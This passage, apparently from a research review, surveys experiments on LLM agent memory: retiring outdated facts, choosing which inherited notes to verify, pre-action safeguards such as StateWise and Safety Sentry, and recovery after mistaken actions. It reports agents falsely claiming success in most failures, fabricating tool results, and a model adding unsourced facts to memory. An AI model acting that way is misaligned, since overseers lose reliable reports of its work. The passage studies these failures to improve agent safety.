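A stronger model didn't always help. When GLM-4.6 managed the memory, ERASE reached 98.0% with full names, while LangMem fell to 61.3%. In LangMem, GLM-4.6 had merged separate statements into career histories, so the current team appeared in a list with all the earlier ones. About a quarter of the memories that came first referred to years after 2020, which the statements didn't cover. The model had apparently added facts from its training, and a later reader couldn't tell them from facts the agent had been given. In Mem0, GLM-4.6 took literally an instruction to extract facts about the user and stored nothing from 307 of 329 statements, since these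 were about other people.

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents ERASE, a system designed to keep what is still true in a partly outdated entry. If the memory contains "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and Mary loses her job, the model can rewrite the entry as "Bob works at UPS". In simulated conversations, this editing improved accuracy on changed facts by about 3 to 8 percentage points over a version that stored the same kind of facts without editing them.

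ERASE made no clear difference when it had to infer that a fact had changed. For example, if Bob takes a job at another company, Jane is no longer his coworker, even if nobody mentions her. Li and colleagues found that the search often missed the entries that needed editing, and that the models, small ones from 2024, reasoned poorly about the entries it did find. Murshed saw the same limit with short names, where ERASE couldn't edit an old entry because its search hadn't returned it.

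### Deleting old facts or keeping them as replaced

Murshed compared overwriting old entries with marking them as invalid, using the same recognition method for both. With the list of names and short forms, the two approaches were equally accurate, at 97.2% with full names and 77.6% with short ones. Keeping the old entries roughly doubled the store, from 467 entries to 995.

The main argument against deletion is that a system can mistake a current fact for an outdated one, as well as miss an outdated one. When the system relied on a similarity threshold, 73 of the 995 statements overwrote the wrong fact, and 26 facts disappeared from memory. ERASE had a similar problem with Qwen2.5-14B, which deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, the search no longer returned any version. If a system only marks an entry as replaced, someone can later find the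 mistake and restore the entry.

If the system wrongly marks a true fact as invalid, the fact is nearly as hard for the agent to find as a deleted one until someone notices the mistake and restores it. With the similarity threshold, marking entries as invalid was slightly less accurate than overwriting them (82.1% compared with 85.9%).

Both approaches also fail when a fact can have several correct values. A politician may hold two offices, and a rule that keeps one value per fact will discard one of them. In a larger test that included such facts, a system with perfect recognition and one entry per fact returned 89.0% of the values that were still valid, while a system that kept everything and favoured recent entries returned 94.0%.

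For an agent that acts on its memory, marking an old fact as superseded is usually better than deleting it, unless a user has asked the system to forget it. Keeping the fact takes more storage, which is cheap, and preserves the history that an investigator needs after a harmful action. The benefit depends on search hiding superseded facts by default, which MemStrata's search does but Graphiti's standard search doesn't.

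### Returning to a team whose plans have changed

All of these methods retire an old fact only when a new statement matches or resembles it. When Xiong and colleagues ran their own version of MemStrata on the propagated conflicts from STALE, it scored within six percentage points of ordinary retrieval for all three models they tested, and worse than ordinary retrieval for one of them. The rule compares statements that share a subject, so it can't detect that a broken leg conflicts with a bike commute.

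The memory system TRACE is designed for agents that return to a team. In the paper's example, an agent has saved a travel itinerary. While it is away, its teammates book another hotel, the railway changes the departure time, and nobody settles when the group will be picked up. The saved itinerary is still relevant and was accurate when the agent recorded it, but parts of it are now unsafe to use.

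TRACE saves the shared information available to the agent when it leaves. When the agent returns, TRACE does the following:

1. It combines the saved information with a record of everything that changed in the meantime, and removes items that have expired or that someone has explicitly replaced.
2. A language model proposes events that might undermine the remaining items. A separate check then decides, for each pair, whether the event really does so.
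3. Each remaining item must be current, relevant to the task, permitted for the agent's role and traceable to a source.
4. TRACE selects a small set of items that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them, it blocks the return or starts the agent with an empty memory.

The agent's private notes come back only if the shared information they were based on has passed these checks.

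One test used equal numbers of cases where the saved information was still valid and cases where it was outdated. The results below are for a large Qwen3.5 model.

| What happens when the agent returns | Valid information kept | Outdated information rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets back everything it had saved | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| It starts with an empty memory | 0% | 100% | 96.4% |
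| TRACE selects what it gets back | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

TRACE was the only one of the three that could tell valid information from outdated information, but the agent answered slightly more questions correctly with no memory than with TRACE, evidently because the task didn't require much of what TRACE had preserved. The STALE conflicts did require memory, and on those the same model answered 52.3% of questions correctly with TRACE and 15.8% with an empty memory. Without the search for implicit conflicts in step 2, TRACE's score fell by about 26 points. In a third test, where the new information explicitly replaced the old, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

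TRACE became less reliable the longer the agent was away. In a smaller test on STALE, accuracy fell from 73.3% after short absences to 43.3% after long ones, while the models had to process twice as much text. TRACE also depends on a complete record of changes, so if a hotel closes and nobody on the team hears about it, the old booking will pass every check.

### Keeping rival conclusions

Retiring an old value makes sense when the new one is clearly right, but an agent's evidence is often ambiguous. The rival conclusions that *Belief Memory* proposes to store each have a score between 0 and 1. In its system, BeliefMem, a new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how strongly a language model thinks the evidence supports it. Further evidence of strength Δ raises the score p to

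p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Suppose a call to an online service times out and the agent gives "the service is down" a score of 0.7. Two more timeouts, each with a strength of 0.7, raise the score to 0.91 and then 0.97. When a later call succeeds, BeliefMem cuts that score to 0.25 and adds the conclusion that the service had only been limiting requests. The next time the agent needs the service, it sees both conclusions with their scores.

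The formula treats every piece of evidence as independent. Three articles that repeat the same invented claim would raise its score as much as three separate observations would, so BeliefMem would not have protected the agents that came to believe in the Smart Band Rowan. The cut to 0.25 is also crude. It is the same whether the earlier conclusion rested on one observation or twenty, so one mistaken message can outweigh a long and consistent record.

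In ALFWorld's simulated households, an agent with BeliefMem completed 58.7% of its tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% without any memory. It did slightly better with only half of the stored experience, completing 59.9%. Hiding the scores and alternatives from the agent lowered its completion rate to 51.8%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a system that stored one conclusion at a time.

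These tests mostly concern uncertain conclusions rather than values that have changed. If BeliefMem stored the two port numbers, it would show the agent 8080 with a high score and 8000 with a score of 0.25. The scores might steer the model away from the old port as effectively as a date would, or seeing both numbers might mislead the model, as it did Qwen2.5-14B. No experiment has tested which of these happens.

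An agent deciding whether to check a belief needs the probability that the belief is wrong, and the scores can't yet be used for this. A language model assigns them by informally judging the evidence, and the scores of rival conclusions need not add up to 1. A designer would first have to measure how often conclusions with a score of, say, 0.9 are true.

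## Experiments on checking and repairing beliefs before an action

A memory system can replace an outdated fact only if someone reports the new one. When nobody does, the agent has to check its beliefs itself before it acts. It has to choose which beliefs to check, and language models often choose badly. A check also does limited good if its result is lost when the conversation ends and the old belief stays in memory for the next task.

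### Two checks for six notes

Nakayashiki studied which beliefs agents check when they can't check them all. In the main scenario, a model plans growth experiments for a software company. It inherits six one-line notes from earlier agents, each with a date and a link to an archived source record, but it may look up the sources of only two. Three days later it chooses one of five actions, such as simplifying onboarding or offering discounts.

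According to the note about discounts, written on day 31, they attracted new customers but reduced renewals and should not be repeated. On day 68, a new analysis traced the reported drop in renewals to an error in the first analysis and approved discounts as a response to price competition, but nobody updated the note. The agent picks its two checks on day 76. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes discounts attractive, and the agent has to decide whether to offer them. If it has looked up the note's source, it has also seen the new analysis, because the archive returns both records together.

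The note's claim that discounts reduce renewals was false from the start, and the company rule it cites against discounts is outdated because it was in force only until day 68.

In the main run, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the discount note in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking two notes at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the note's warning with neutral text, the share rose to 66.9%. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a firm instruction at the end of a note may make the matter look settled.

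When the agents chose both checks themselves, they still followed the rule in 77.3% of the episodes where the company had withdrawn it. Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to look up the discount note. The table shows how many decisions agreed with the current record.

| Scenario | Agent chooses both checks | One check goes to the expired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
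| Discounts, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Discounts, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier results come from a corrected version of that scenario. In the original version, which had an inconsistent deadline, the number rose from 38 to 130.

The agents almost always accepted the correction once they saw it. In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to look up the discount note decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. In STALE, by contrast, models often ignored new evidence they had been given. The archive makes the conflict much easier to see, because it marks the old record as superseded and states the new conclusion.

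Nakayashiki could redirect the check only by knowing in advance which rule had expired, so the result measures what better choices could achieve, but a designer could not use this method. A later run tested whether any unrequested record would have helped. Agents made 145 correct decisions out of 150 when they received the discount record, 35 when they received a different record, and 24 when they chose both checks themselves.

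The problem also depends on how many checks agents are allowed. With one, two, three or four checks, they checked the discount note in 5.3%, 17.0%, 41.7% and 88.7% of episodes, respectively. They evidently treated it as worth checking, but only after several others.

In this scenario, the outdated belief makes the company miss an opportunity. The belief can also go uncorrected, because an agent that avoids discounts never tests the rule. When the company still opposed discounts but the note no longer included the rule, agents made the opposite error and chose discounts in 32 of 150 episodes.

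### What directs the checks

Agents tend to check the notes behind the plan they already favour. In one episode that Nakayashiki reproduces in full, Claude Haiku 4.5 intended to improve the in-product messages for new users, and it used its two checks on the notes about those messages and about onboarding.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, tested this tendency by describing two plans and changing only the letter that identified the active one. Agents that could make only one check looked up the discount note in 88.0% of episodes when the discount plan was active and in 10.0% when the onboarding plan was active. Checking the reasons for a plan is sensible because they may be wrong. But a belief that rules out an alternative can also be decision-critical, since the agent might have chosen that alternative without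 it.

Showing dates did not clearly help. In one of the earlier experiments, every note carried the date of its latest source record, and three notes, including the one about discounts, had a source newer than the note. Agents looked up the discount note in 15.3% of episodes with these dates and 19.3% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. They more often looked up another of the three, whose newer record only confirmed it. A date can show that a source has changed without showing whether the change matters for the decision.

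Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the available actions. In a store with three such notes, one of them outdated, the rule raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Redirecting a check to the outdated note had produced 149 correct decisions in the same store.

With only one check, however, agents following the rule checked the outdated note in 43.7% of episodes. Without the rule the figure was 0.3%, but picking at random among the three prohibitions would have achieved 33%. The rule leads agents to check prohibitions but does little to help them identify the expired one. The expired prohibition also happened to concern the most tempting action. An agent with fifty prohibitions in memory and two checks might use both on prohibitions that are still in force.

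The effect of such a rule depends on its wording and on the model. In the follow-up experiments, Nakayashiki added a line to the memory store about which note to check first. Claude Opus 5 complied in none of 40 episodes when the line gave only the note's identifier, in all 40 when the line described the kind of note to look for, and in only 2 of 40 when the line gave the description followed by the identifier. In a later test, adding that the operator had set this priority restored compliance to 25 of 25. The three GPT-5.6 models complied whether the line gave the identifier, the description or both.

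A checking rule that improves one model's decisions can worsen another's. After the company had withdrawn its objection to discounts, the description raised Claude Opus 5's correct decisions from 0 to 25 out of 25, but it lowered Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correct decisions by 32 percentage points. Fable 5.1 looked up the discount note in 12 of 25 episodes without the description and in 2 of 25 with it. Designers therefore need to retest a checking rule whenever the underlying model changes.

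### Stopping or checking when a belief is doubtful

A separate program can choose the checks instead of the model. In Song and Cai (2026), *Ask the World Before Acting*, a program gives every belief a priority by adding four scores between 0 and 1:

priority = importance to the task + relevance to the proposed action + time since the last check + the agent's stated uncertainty

The agent checks its highest-priority belief if that priority exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left. It then corrects the belief and plans again. Each check takes up a step that the agent could have used for the task.

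Adding the scores can lead an agent to check the wrong belief. Suppose an agent is about to force-push to a branch that it believes is unprotected. That belief scores 0.8 for importance, 1 for relevance, 0.3 for age and 0.1 for uncertainty, for a total of 2.2. A belief about an unrelated server scores 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.4. The agent therefore checks the server, although nothing it could learn there would affect its decision to push.

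Wang and colleagues compared an adapted version of this method with their own system on simulated phone tasks, such as sending a message to a contact. Their system values a check by whether its result could change the decision. The rate of harmful actions is the share of all cases in which the safeguard let a harmful action through.

| Before acting, the agent | Harmful actions | Cases in which it acted | Average cost of checks |
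|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 66.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Checks beliefs by priority score | 49.0% | 87.0% | 2.02 |
| Checks everything it can | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| Uses Wang and colleagues' system | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 |

Checking everything still let harmful actions through, probably because some beliefs had no check and some checks gave wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' system could decline to act in such cases. It acted less than half the time, but it carried out every proposed action that was safe. The table leaves out cases where the agent had misunderstood the task or planned the wrong action from the start. With those included, 7.0% of runs using the system caused harm.

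The advantage shrank in another simulated environment, AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues tested a simplified version. The share of harmful actions fell from 19.0% without checks to 7.9%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Checking everything reduced harmful actions to 6.3% and completed tasks to 11.0%.

A simulation in *SafeCommit* separates the effects of stopping and checking. It uses no language model and generates cases in which an agent's memory supports several interpretations. Acting on the most plausible one was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. Stopping unless an action was safe under every remaining interpretation reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent succeeded in only 44.7% of cases. Allowing up to two checks before stopping raised success to 97.4%, with 2.6% unsafe actions. The true interpretation was always among those the agent considered, which isn't guaranteed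 for real agents.

In this simulation, which interpretation the agent checked mattered less than whether it checked one at all. An agent that checked one interpretation at random and then acted on the best remaining one succeeded in 95.2% of cases, although 4.8% of its actions were unsafe.

A check also has to address the particular doubt. *SafeCommit* gives the example of a directory that may since have become shared. The agent can resolve this doubt by checking whether the directory is now a link and who owns it, but asking the user "are you sure?" may not resolve it.

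### How StateWise repairs a belief

Blocking a force push leaves the outdated note in memory. StateWise, by Peng and colleagues, also corrects the note. In the case of the force push, it proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the stored records that bear on the proposed action, such as those about the branch and the project's rules.
2. It removes or changes one record, keeps everything else the same and has the agent plan again. Without the note about protection, the agent proposes a pull request, so the note is decision-critical. StateWise compares the operation, its target, its arguments and its scope, so a mere change of wording doesn't count. These trial runs leave the memory store unchanged.
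3. It verifies each decision-critical record. If the record's age, source and any conflicting evidence don't settle the matter, StateWise makes a read-only query for a fact that a program can observe, such as the branch's settings. For a preference or intention, it asks the developer. It then labels the record valid, defective or unresolved.
4. It writes the correction to memory, but only for the scope that the evidence covers, in this case one branch of one repository. The old value stays on record as superseded, together with the evidence against it.
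5. The agent plans again from the corrected memory and proposes a pull request. A final check compares this action with the verified facts, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the check fails or a necessary belief is still unresolved, the agent stops.

Changing one record at a time can miss a defect that appears in two records. Suppose two notes list the branch as unprotected. If only one is removed, the agent still proposes a force push because of the other, so neither note seems to affect the decision. Removing both would reveal the problem. To find which facts an action's safety depended on, Wang and colleagues tested facts in pairs when changing each one separately made no difference. Twenty records form 190 pairs, so a system can't run the planner for every pair before every action.

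StateWise partly guards against this. If the trial runs are inconclusive and the action could have serious consequences, it also verifies records with a strong recorded link to the action. But the tests of StateWise used one defective record at a time, so they don't show how well this works when several errors interact.

### One corrupted record in 150 coding tasks

Peng and colleagues developed StateWise on 40 cases and then tested it on 150 others involving code repositories, software environments and user settings. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 of these and stop in the other 25. GPT-5.6 Sol did the planning. The first three rows of the table show results for the agent without StateWise and differ only in the record in question.

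| Record in memory | Correct and safe outcomes | Required operations completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Only the corrupted record changed between the first two rows, so it must have caused the additional failures. This comparison applies the three-part failure test to a whole set of tasks. But Peng and colleagues chose cases in which the record mattered, so 42.7% is not an estimate of how often a random memory error leads to an unsafe action.

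Deleting the record removed most of the danger but restored little of the agent's ability to do the work, because without the correct information the agent didn't know which environment or branch to use. In FrozenLake, by contrast, agents did best without any memory because they could see the whole grid.

StateWise performed better with a corrupted record than the unaided agent did with a correct one. Restoring the record can't explain all of StateWise's gain, since a repaired record is at best as good as one that was correct from the start. The difference between the unaided agent's results with corrupted and correct memory, 42 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate of the repair's contribution than the full gain. The other 13 or so points must come from elsewhere in the procedure, perhaps from the fresh observations or from giving the agent another chance to plan.

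StateWise took no unsafe actions in 150 cases, but its true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as about 2%, if the cases are independent. In a separate set of 150 cases, the record's value was correct but its date, source or context was defective. StateWise reached the correct outcome in 88.0% of these, again with no unsafe actions. On a set of 20 cases, its rate of correct outcomes ranged from 80.0% to 94.4% across four planning models.

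Peng and colleagues also removed parts of StateWise one at a time. The share of correct outcomes fell by 78.7 percentage points without verification and by 76.7 without writing the correction to memory. Both versions did worse than an agent with no safeguard, and neither completed any required operations. They scored about the same as an agent that always stopped, which would get 25 of the 150 cases right, or 16.7%. So StateWise can't function without these steps, but the drops overstate how much an ordinary agent would gain from adding them.

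Corrections also had to apply to the right type of record and scope. Removing the rules that tie evidence to a particular record type and scope lowered the share of correct outcomes by 27.3 points. Removing either the last round of planning or the final check lowered it by only 2.7 points.

### Approval prompts, risk screening and reminders

Many coding agents ask for a person's approval before a risky step. On the same 150 cases, approval prompts prevented every unsafe action, but the agent reached the correct outcome in only 36.0% of cases, slightly less than the 38.7% without any safeguard. When the prompt also included the agent's reasons, correct outcomes rose to 40.7%. An approver can reject a force push, but the agent doesn't learn from the rejection that the branch is protected or that it should open a pull request.

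The approvers in these tests were simulated, and real people would probably have let some unsafe actions through. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, cite long-standing automation research showing that frequent prompts lead people to approve requests out of habit. They object to requiring confirmation for a whole category of commands, because such rules interrupt the user as much for writing to a scratch file as for deleting a home directory.

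Their system, Safety Sentry, reviews each action separately. A small model reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a note about the user, and assigns probabilities to executing the action, asking the user and refusing. If refusal isn't the most probable option, the system calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q reaches a threshold set by the operator. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing give q = 0.67. The system would execute the action at a threshold of 0.5 and ask at a threshold of 0.8.

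Peng and colleagues compared StateWise with Safety Sentry and two other safeguards on another set of 150 cases, 105 that required an operation and 45 that required stopping. StateWise reached the correct outcome in 88.7% of cases, completed 84.8% of the required operations and took no unsafe actions. Safety Sentry kept its rate of unsafe actions to 4.7% but completed only 3.9% of the operations.

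In Chen and colleagues' tests, Safety Sentry chose among executing, asking and refusing more accurately than the strongest general models, which were right about 70 to 73% of the time. But judging an action as risky doesn't give the agent the fact it needs to find a safe one. A reviewer that uses the user's stored preferences can also be misled by them. If a note lists a routine deletion as approved in advance and the user has since changed their mind, the reviewer starts from the same outdated belief as the agent.

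The simplest alternative was a reminder to inspect the workspace and refresh any relevant information, which left the agent to decide what to inspect and when. The agent refreshed something in 105 of the 150 cases, but it reached the correct outcome in only 42.0% of cases and took an unsafe action in 15.3%. As in Nakayashiki's experiments, being able to check was not enough, because the agent also had to pick the right belief to check and revise its plan. Another method, in which the model used feedback from tools to criticise and correct its own output, reached the correct outcome in 48.0% of runs but took an unsafe action in 28.0%.

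### Asking a person to verify a belief

An agent that asks the developer a factual question, such as "Is the release branch still open to direct changes?", can use the answer to correct its belief and can store it for later tasks. A request for approval, such as "May I force-push?", only gets a yes or no about one action. The questions in StateWise are factual, and they name the disputed fact and where it applies.

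An agent can verify some beliefs only by asking a person, such as whether a developer still wants the old logs kept or which of two designs they prefer. For facts that a program can observe, a person may be the worse source. The developer who set up the branch in March may not know that a colleague protected it in April, and would then confirm the agent's outdated note. StateWise reduces this risk by inspecting observable facts first and asking people about their intentions.

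An agent must also recognise when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Its method gathers many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With at most five questions per task, the method struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents tested, including one running on GPT-5.5.

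An outdated belief gives an agent no particular reason to feel uncertain, so safeguards that rely on uncertainty can miss it. Ask-or-Assume, one of the safeguards that Peng and colleagues tested, asks the user when the agent is unsure. In a test with a corrupted memory, it led to a correct outcome in only 9.4% of first tasks. An agent that reads a clear note about a branch, for example, already has an answer and sees no reason to ask. StateWise instead looks for beliefs that affect the action and that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, so it can question a belief that the agent holds with confidence.

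Simulated developers answered StateWise's questions. A real developer may be away, misunderstand the question or give an answer that holds for one project but not another. Two developers may also want different things. Peng and colleagues say longer studies with deployed agents should examine conflicting corrections and partial evidence.

### Whether a repair lasts

Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks each to test whether one repair would help with later tasks. StateWise could repair the defective record during the first task. Before each new task, they cleared the conversation and reset the workspace, so only the memory store carried over.

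| Condition | First task correct | Later tasks correct | All three later tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 93.8% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Corrupted memory | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| No memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrupted memory with Safety Sentry | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Corrupted memory with Ask-or-Assume | 9.4% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Corrupted memory with StateWise | 90.6% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

After a repair, the agent did about as well as one that had started with correct memory. In the last column, the two differ by one sequence (29 of 32 compared with 28). The retrieved memories included the repaired record in 97.9% of the later cases, which supports the explanation that the agent used the correction rather than rediscovering the fact each time.

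The agent without memory got every task in these sequences wrong, while in the 150 main cases 45.3% were still correct after the record was deleted, so the sequences depended more heavily on the record. In ordinary work, an agent can sometimes find the right setting in the repository without consulting its memory, and a lasting repair would then make less difference.

A repaired record can also become outdated. If the owners lift the branch's protection in July, the correction from May is no longer true, and it may be harder to correct than the original note because it comes with evidence and a record of verification. StateWise keeps that evidence and can check the record again when it affects another action, but the four-task sequences tested only reusing a correction, not replacing one.

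A mistaken repair would persist in the same way. If a verifier read the settings of a test copy and StateWise wrote the result to the main repository's record, every later task would start from an error that looks verified. Making sure the evidence applies to the record being corrected therefore matters more for a lasting correction than for a check that affects only one action.

### Facts without a ready-made verifier

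StateWise relies on people to describe each tool in advance. They specify which parts of an action depend on stored facts, what kinds of facts these are and which read-only query can verify each one. For a force push, the description would link the target branch to the stored record of whether it is protected and to a query of GitHub's settings.

With such descriptions, StateWise worked well outside the projects used to develop it. Of the 150 main cases, 106 involved repositories, operations, kinds of facts or combinations of these that were absent from the development cases. StateWise achieved correct outcomes in 93.4% of these 106 cases and 93.2% of the other 44. The procedure therefore transferred to new tools, but someone first had to work out which beliefs mattered to those tools and how to check them.

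Wang and colleagues' system itself proposes the facts that an action depends on, using a language model and a set of rules. In tests with unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar kinds of data and loosely worded requests, it identified between 92% and 96% of the facts that mattered. Because of the facts it missed, harmful actions went ahead in 8 to 15% of these cases. A later filter can discard irrelevant facts, but it can't add missing ones.

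Some beliefs have no suitable query. For example, a purchasing agent may have a two-year-old note that a supplier delivers on time, but no database to consult and no colleague who has dealt with the supplier since. StateWise would label the note unresolved and stop if the order depended on it. Stopping avoids a bad order, but someone still has to test the supplier another way, for instance by placing a small order first.

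## Experiments on recovery after a mistaken action

Suppose the coding agent has force-pushed to the release branch and removed three of a colleague's commits. The agent's history now records a successful push, and the repository is missing the commits. Restoring the commits doesn't correct the agent's note about the branch, so each needs its own repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the two repairs separately because a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world.

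When a system shortens an agent's history or hands its task to another agent, it can keep or omit the record of past mistakes. An agent can learn from the record that something in the world may need fixing, but models tend to do worse when their context contains their own errors. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tests what happens when the history doesn't match the state of the world.

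### A corrected history and an uncorrected world

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up and committing the right value for each slot. It started from 319 states, saved from unfinished runs, in which the agent had committed a wrong value. The history was edited, but the wrong value stayed in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued for up to 24 steps. Recovery was measured as the share of the next three unfinished slots (two if only two remained) that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counted as unfinished.

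| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus an empty note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had set the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note named the mistaken step, gave the correct value and warned that the wrong one was still in place. It raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over an empty note of the same length. The rewritten history also contained the correct value, but it lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving the history alone.

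Of the 15.2 points the note added, 11.6 came from the slot it named. In a separate experiment on the same states, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the error without giving the correct value made no clear difference. Telling an agent about an error may therefore help little if the system cannot also supply the correct value.

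Pakhomov and colleagues can't tell whether truth itself made the difference, because the note and the rewrite also differed in other ways. The note came as a message from the user, kept the error in view and implied that work remained. The rewrite appeared as the agent's own action, hid the error and implied that the slot was finished. Earlier studies found that some models catch an error more readily when it seems to be the user's, which would give the note an advantage. Testing a false note, and a truthful correction written into the history, would help separate these explanations.

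The results rule out simple copying, because the rewritten history should have helped if the models had just repeated any value they saw. They may instead have used the history as a list of remaining work and skipped the slot marked as done. But that slot accounts for only 2.3 points of the loss, and the other 4.1 came from slots the edit didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

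In a further test, the researchers repaired a slot, and the history claimed success for either that slot or a different one. Models scored 4.6 points higher on other slots when the claim matched the repair. The test did not reveal the answers for the scored slots. But the effect was clear for only one of the two slots tested in each state, and the researchers couldn't complete the planned runs.

### True and false receipts

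Pakhomov and colleagues also kept the history the same while changing the state of the environment. They used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, such as email, on top of a database. They interrupted 65 tasks just after the agent's first successful change to the data, such as saving a draft. They then restored the database to its state before or after that change, and gave the model that took over either the original success receipt or a message that the operation had failed and changed nothing. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

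| Receipt | Write absent from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% (false receipt) | 48.8% (true receipt) |
| Reports failure | 45.4% (true receipt) | 38.5% (false receipt) |

A success receipt lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when the write was absent and raised it by 10.4 points when the write was present. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is 27.3 points. It measures how much the effect of a success receipt depends on whether the write was present. A model that ignored receipts and always checked the database would have an interaction of about zero.

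The models did check to some extent. After a success receipt, they repeated the request in 52.7% of runs when the write was missing and in 10.4% when it was there. The false failure receipt led to duplicate rows, which would mean paying twice if the row were a payment. In the 40 tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51.3% of runs, compared with 3.8% after a true success receipt.

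The researchers repeated the test with six more models. Each figure below is the change in the task completion rate, in percentage points, when the receipt shows success instead of failure.

| Model | Write absent | Write present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.8 | +16.2 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 | 39.2 |
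| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 | 1.5 |

The interaction was positive at the 97.5% confidence level for six of the eight models, and at the 95% level for a seventh, GPT-5. GPT-4o mini repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of what the receipt and the database showed. The models' normal success rates differ widely, so the table is not a ranking of how easily a receipt misleads them.

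The wording of the receipts may explain part of the effect. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which could lead a model to write the row again, while some success receipts contained useful details such as the identifier of a draft. In a related experiment on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was much smaller, at 3.9 points, and was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

### How often history and world disagree

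Pakhomov and colleagues selected or created the disagreements, so the experiments don't measure how common they are. But one kind often arose without any intervention. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of the 1,350 original AgentCE-Bench runs, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid still held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts correctly confirmed that the tool had stored what the agent asked for, but they couldn't show whether the agent had asked for the right value. On AppWorld, all 72 writes that the original agents made successfully had taken effect.

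Agents can also falsely report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents designed to explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld. On another benchmark, the rate of false success was 44 to 52% in ordinary settings but 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions.

One safeguard is to check whether an action took effect. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a read-only check after each action returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is useful because a change may take time to appear, and an agent that treats the delay as a failure may repeat the action. This kind of check would catch a draft that was never saved, but not one that was saved correctly and addressed to the wrong person.

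### What a handoff should say about a past error

These results suggest that a summary should keep a record of a mistake for as long as its effects remain. For the release branch, the entry "delivered the changes through a pull request" would omit damage that is still in the repository. A more useful entry would be "force-pushed on 12 May, which removed three commits; they are still missing, and the branch is protected". Once someone has restored the commits, the entry should record that too, so that the next agent doesn't try to restore them again.

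Deleting a failed step from the context can also hurt recovery. In a study of small models by Esmail Gumaan, cited by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents repeated the failed call most often when they retried from a clean context without that step.

A handoff should also separate what a tool reported from what the agent concluded. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it never obtained. Tools that returned partial data caused this more often than tools that plainly refused. If a summary repeats such an assertion without its source, the next agent can't distinguish it from a result that a tool actually returned.

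Pakhomov and colleagues changed one receipt or added one note at a time, so they didn't test a complete method of summarising. They propose testing one by restoring saved states and measuring how well agents finish the task with each version of the history.

### Rolling back the history and the environment together

If the environment allows it, a system can return both the agent and its surroundings to a point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short account of what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files to that checkpoint and adds the account to the restored context.

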